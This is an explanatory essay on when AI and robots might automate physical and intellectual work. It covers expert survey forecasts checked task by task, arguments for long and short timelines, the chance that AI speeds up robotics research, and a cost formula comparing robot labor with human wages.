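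The head of Anthropic's Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code it merged in May. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, however. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use a stricter test: whether a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 they were still forecasting when that test would be met.

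The part of the prediction about manual skills has also held, though it was the safer part. No surgical robot that American regulators had cleared by 2023 could perform a whole procedure with minimal human help. The makers of two leading humanoids say their robots can't yet handle every staircase or doorway, so a robot plumber might have trouble getting to some repairs.

Management would be a better test, because the explanations make different predictions about it. It is evolutionarily new, and people differ enormously in how well they do it, so by Erdil's rule it should be automated early. But a shortage of data should delay that, because a chief executive makes few big decisions and it can take years to see whether they were right. Erdil expects this shortage to be especially severe and thinks AI will make managers more productive rather than replace them. If machines become good at running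 companies before they can repair cars, the evolutionary explanation will look much stronger.

### What researchers forecast, task by task

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do particular tasks. Some of the dates they forecast have now passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in May and June 2016. The wiring question was added in the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes. Each date in the table is the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of success.

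| Task | Survey | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | Early 2020 | About on time: Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in a tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Late by almost five years so far |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2016 | Mid-2022 | Unclear: AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
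| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | Early 2026 | Early: chatbots could do this years ago |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2016 | Early 2028 | Close, and not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 2016 | 2034 | Not due |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not due |
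| Replace surgeons, at lower cost | 2016 | 2053 | Not due |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2016 | About 2060 | Perhaps already close |

The researchers' Go forecast may yet prove right, although people sometimes quote it as an embarrassing mistake because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey. The question limited the machine to a human's amount of practice, and AlphaGo Zero was still playing like a beginner after that many games.

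Laundry folding is the clearest example of a missed forecast. Figure's robot is allowed up to three minutes to fold a towel, and Physical Intelligence's policies for household tasks, tested in late 2025, were about five times slower than a person. Neither company has shown a robot that folds shirts as fast as a shop assistant. Researchers had already become less hopeful by 2019, when the typical respondent in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave laundry folding a 55% chance of being automated within ten years and a 92% chance within twenty. Only 16 people answered that version of the question.

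The forecasts may be better than the missed dates suggest, for two reasons. Events given a 50% chance of happening by some date should fail to happen by then about half the time. The later surveys also count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. This second reason is weaker for laundry, because several well-funded companies have been trying to automate it.

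Mathematics seems to be decades ahead of schedule. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for publishable theorems had already moved from about 2060 to about 2045. OpenAI's manuscripts may meet much of the description, though journals have yet to judge most of them and it isn't clear how far the model chose its own theorems. So the researchers were too optimistic about a chore and too pessimistic about one of the hardest intellectual tasks on the list, which is the mistake Moravec's paradox describes. Running fits this pattern slightly less well, because it is a bodily skill and roughly on schedule. A robot at the half-marathon record pace would cover 5 km in about 13 minutes 30 seconds, about 5% slower than the human road record for that distance.

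The surveyed researchers don't seem to have believed in the paradox. In 2016 they expected machines to replace surgeons several decades before AI researchers. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents each named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often in computing and mathematics, followed by science, health care, management and the arts. No group of manual trades was in the top five. Perhaps the respondents were right that the deepest parts of research will last longest, but people also tend to know the difficulties of their own work better than those of plumbing.

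Researchers' overall forecasts are hard to interpret. In the latest survey, from December 2024, they gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for every occupation was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests one possible reason for a similar gap in 2023, which is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". If so, the 56-year gap partly reflects how much longer researchers expect physical work to take to automate than mental work. Nobody has tested this, and the questions differ in other ways.

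The wording of the question also affects the forecasts a great deal. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks put it 17 years away. The answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the published dates also depend on choices about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Other reasonable choices could easily move the 2040 date for electrical wiring by a decade. Between 2016 and the later surveys, 15 of the 18 task forecasts that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares moved later, as did the date for surgeons.

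### Reasons to expect a long wait

Rodney Brooks is the best-known proponent of long timelines. He thinks companies are training humanoids without the touch data they need, so he expects the successful robots of about 2040 to have wheels, several arms and possibly five-fingered hands, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune*. He thinks people will still call them humanoids, but will have forgotten today's models and most of the money spent on them.

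Brooks allows for useful robots in 15 years. He mainly disputes their shape and how companies are training them. Even if he is entirely right about legs, a wheeled robot could take over much of a cleaner's job.

On 1 January 2018 he also posted a list of predictions with dates on his website, and he has reviewed it every January since. He wrote that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that he hoped to see them by 2040. He predicted that a robot that could get around almost any American home would not appear even as a laboratory demonstration before 2026, or as an affordable product before 2035. In his review five years later, he said he expected progress to be slower overall than he had thought in 2018.

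Most of these are "no earlier than" dates, so only early success can prove them wrong. The two about robots look sound so far. Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes came in September 2026, just inside Brooks's limit for a demonstration. He also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a restricted area, but Waymo's customers have done roughly that for years. Brooks could reply that remote staff advise the cars, but the example still shows that a sceptic who knows robots well can predict a date that is most of a decade too late.

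Ken Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap also belongs on this side, although it measures an amount of data rather than predicting a date. How long the gap takes to close depends on how quickly people collect recordings, and that rate has already jumped.

Another argument for delay is that hardware matures slowly. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands can now be extremely dexterous but can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which easily find a single grain of sand. A robot strong enough for heavy labour can also hurt the people near it. Parts wear out too. The Brooklyn company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent ten times a minute, day and night, would reach that number in just under four years. Engineers can test a wire in less time by bending it faster, but they can't be sure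 of the result from a computer simulation.

### Reasons to expect a short one

Humanoid robots are getting much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that one of Righetti's first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s and that an equivalent machine from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one such manufacturer, fell by 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Other industries helped lower prices, as makers of consumer drones created a market for small, strong motors and makers of electric cars did the same for batteries.

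As robots get cheaper, more of them will be in use, and each one can record data as it works. William Shi, AgiBot's head of European operations, sees this as the long-term answer to the data shortage. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would start selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027.

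Sceptics reply that a low price doesn't make a robot capable. Unitree's average price may have fallen partly because of sales of smaller, simpler models. According to the research firm Counterpoint, more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. A robot used for dancing collects little data that would help with plumbing. Larger fleets therefore help only if people buy robots to work, which requires the robots to be fairly good already.

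A second argument is that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected slower progress than occurred, as had AI experts to a lesser degree. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. But progress on computers doesn't automatically carry over to robots, and the laundry forecast was too optimistic. The most recent expert forecasts have the same limitation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an even chance that by 2030 a model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, but this forecast doesn't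 cover physical tasks of the same length, such as rewiring.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) gives a more general reason to distrust long forecasts. He thinks extrapolation works well for tasks that machines can already do a little, and badly for tasks they can't do at all. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write down the procedure, but neural networks soon proved them wrong. Before such a breakthrough, a machine's score stays near zero, so extending the trend in a straight line would put success decades or centuries away.

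As an alternative, Erdil reasons from the brain. It shows that a learning method small enough to fit in the genome can produce human skills from a lifetime's data. Since engineers now have comparable computing power, what they mostly lack is the method. He estimates how likely they are to find it:

- People have already spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI. Physical limits suggest that evolution's whole search took at most 10⁴⁵.
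- The search for a method as good as the brain's could need any amount in between, and Erdil gives each factor of ten the same probability.
- Starting from 10³⁰ there are 15 factors of ten to cover. He expects total computing to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them, so the chance of success is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%.

He halves this to 10% because his model may be wrong. He then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because engineers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

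The answer depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, it would have only six factors of ten to cover, and the same method would give 50%. The calculation also doesn't apply neatly to manual skills. Erdil says that engineers can match a person's lifetime of data for most tasks, but nobody has recorded anything like a lifetime of touch. He doesn't treat the calculation as grounds for expecting human-level AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that he has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

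### Could AI speed up robotics itself?

The last skills could be automated sooner if machines first master mathematics, programming and AI research, because they can then work on robotics. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

How much this would help robotics depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose programming and analysis take 60% of a project's time and tests on real robots take 40%. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if programming and analysis took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. But suppose better simulators also replace three-quarters of the physical tests, and the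 simulated tests take a tenth of the time. The project then takes 10% for the remaining physical tests, 3% for the simulated ones and 6% for programming and analysis. That is 19% of the original time, so the project goes more than five times as fast.

Short and long forecasts therefore differ mainly over simulation. Engineers can simulate running well enough for the results to carry over to real robots, and running robots improved enormously in a year. They can't yet simulate a wet glass between two fingers or an artery under fat nearly as well. If AI systems learn to build accurate simulators of contact, robots could have skilled hands within a few years. If robot hands can only be tested reliably on real objects, those tests will limit progress even if the rest of the research gets much faster.

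There is little direct evidence yet of a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes systems that propose and test changes to their own code, including changes that make them better at further changes, but cautions that these results don't demonstrate such an acceleration. The AI Futures Project, which expects one, published a scenario in 2025 with human-level AI arriving in 2027. Observer reports that in February 2026 the group found that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and moved its forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

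### Able to do the job, but too expensive

A machine that can do a task won't necessarily replace the person who does it. The survey question about wiring a house asks only whether a top laboratory could build a system that does it, at any price. An electrician's employer also cares what it costs. A rough formula for the cost of getting as much work from a robot as a person does in an hour is

cost = (C / L + r + s·w) / v

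C is the robot's price, L is the number of hours it lasts, and r is the hourly cost of power and repairs. A person paid w an hour has to supervise the robot for a share s of the time, and v is the robot's speed relative to a human worker's. The table uses assumed values of $20 an hour for w, 10,000 hours for L, and $3 an hour for r.

| Price of robot | Speed compared with a person | Share of time supervised | Cost of one person-hour of work |
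|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | One-fifth | None | $40 |
| $50,000 | Half | None | $16 |
| $50,000 | Half | 20% | $24 |
| $20,000 | Half | 20% | $18 |
| Free | One-fifth | 20% | $35 |

Even a free robot costs more than the worker if it runs at a fifth of human speed and someone has to supervise it 20% of the time. Falling prices, the most visible sign of progress, matter less in this example than speed and supervision. Remote workers in low-wage countries can reduce the cost of supervision, and some companies already use them to watch over small fleets of delivery vehicles. Slowness also matters less at night in an empty house, where nobody is waiting for the robot to finish.

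Current cleaning prices from Tau Robotics and Asimov are a poor guide to real costs, because both companies presumably want recordings as well as money. In San Francisco, Tau charges $60 an hour to clean a home with a humanoid, according to Hindustan Times, six times the starting price of a repeat visit from Asimov's human cleaners.

The same problem arises without robots. Erdil cites an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) that only 23% of the tasks exposed to automation by computer vision would be worth automating at current costs. The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this figure to the roughly 20% of work he took to be exposed to language models, which left 4.6% worth automating. Assuming modest savings on each task, he estimated that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Erdil objects that this describes slightly better versions of today's systems, and that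 most of the gains will come from tasks machines can't do yet. His objection is reasonable, but automating a newly possible task also has to be worth the cost, and the first machines to do a task are usually slow and need supervision.

Even a machine that is cheaper than a worker may take decades to spread. AI as Normal Technology mentions that factories needed about 40 years to replace steam with electric power. A robot electrician would have some advantages over an electric motor in 1890, since it could use existing tools, ladders and doorways. But it would have to satisfy building inspectors and insurers. Older houses would also be harder to work on than the new home in the survey question, because their wiring is behind plaster and may not match any plan.
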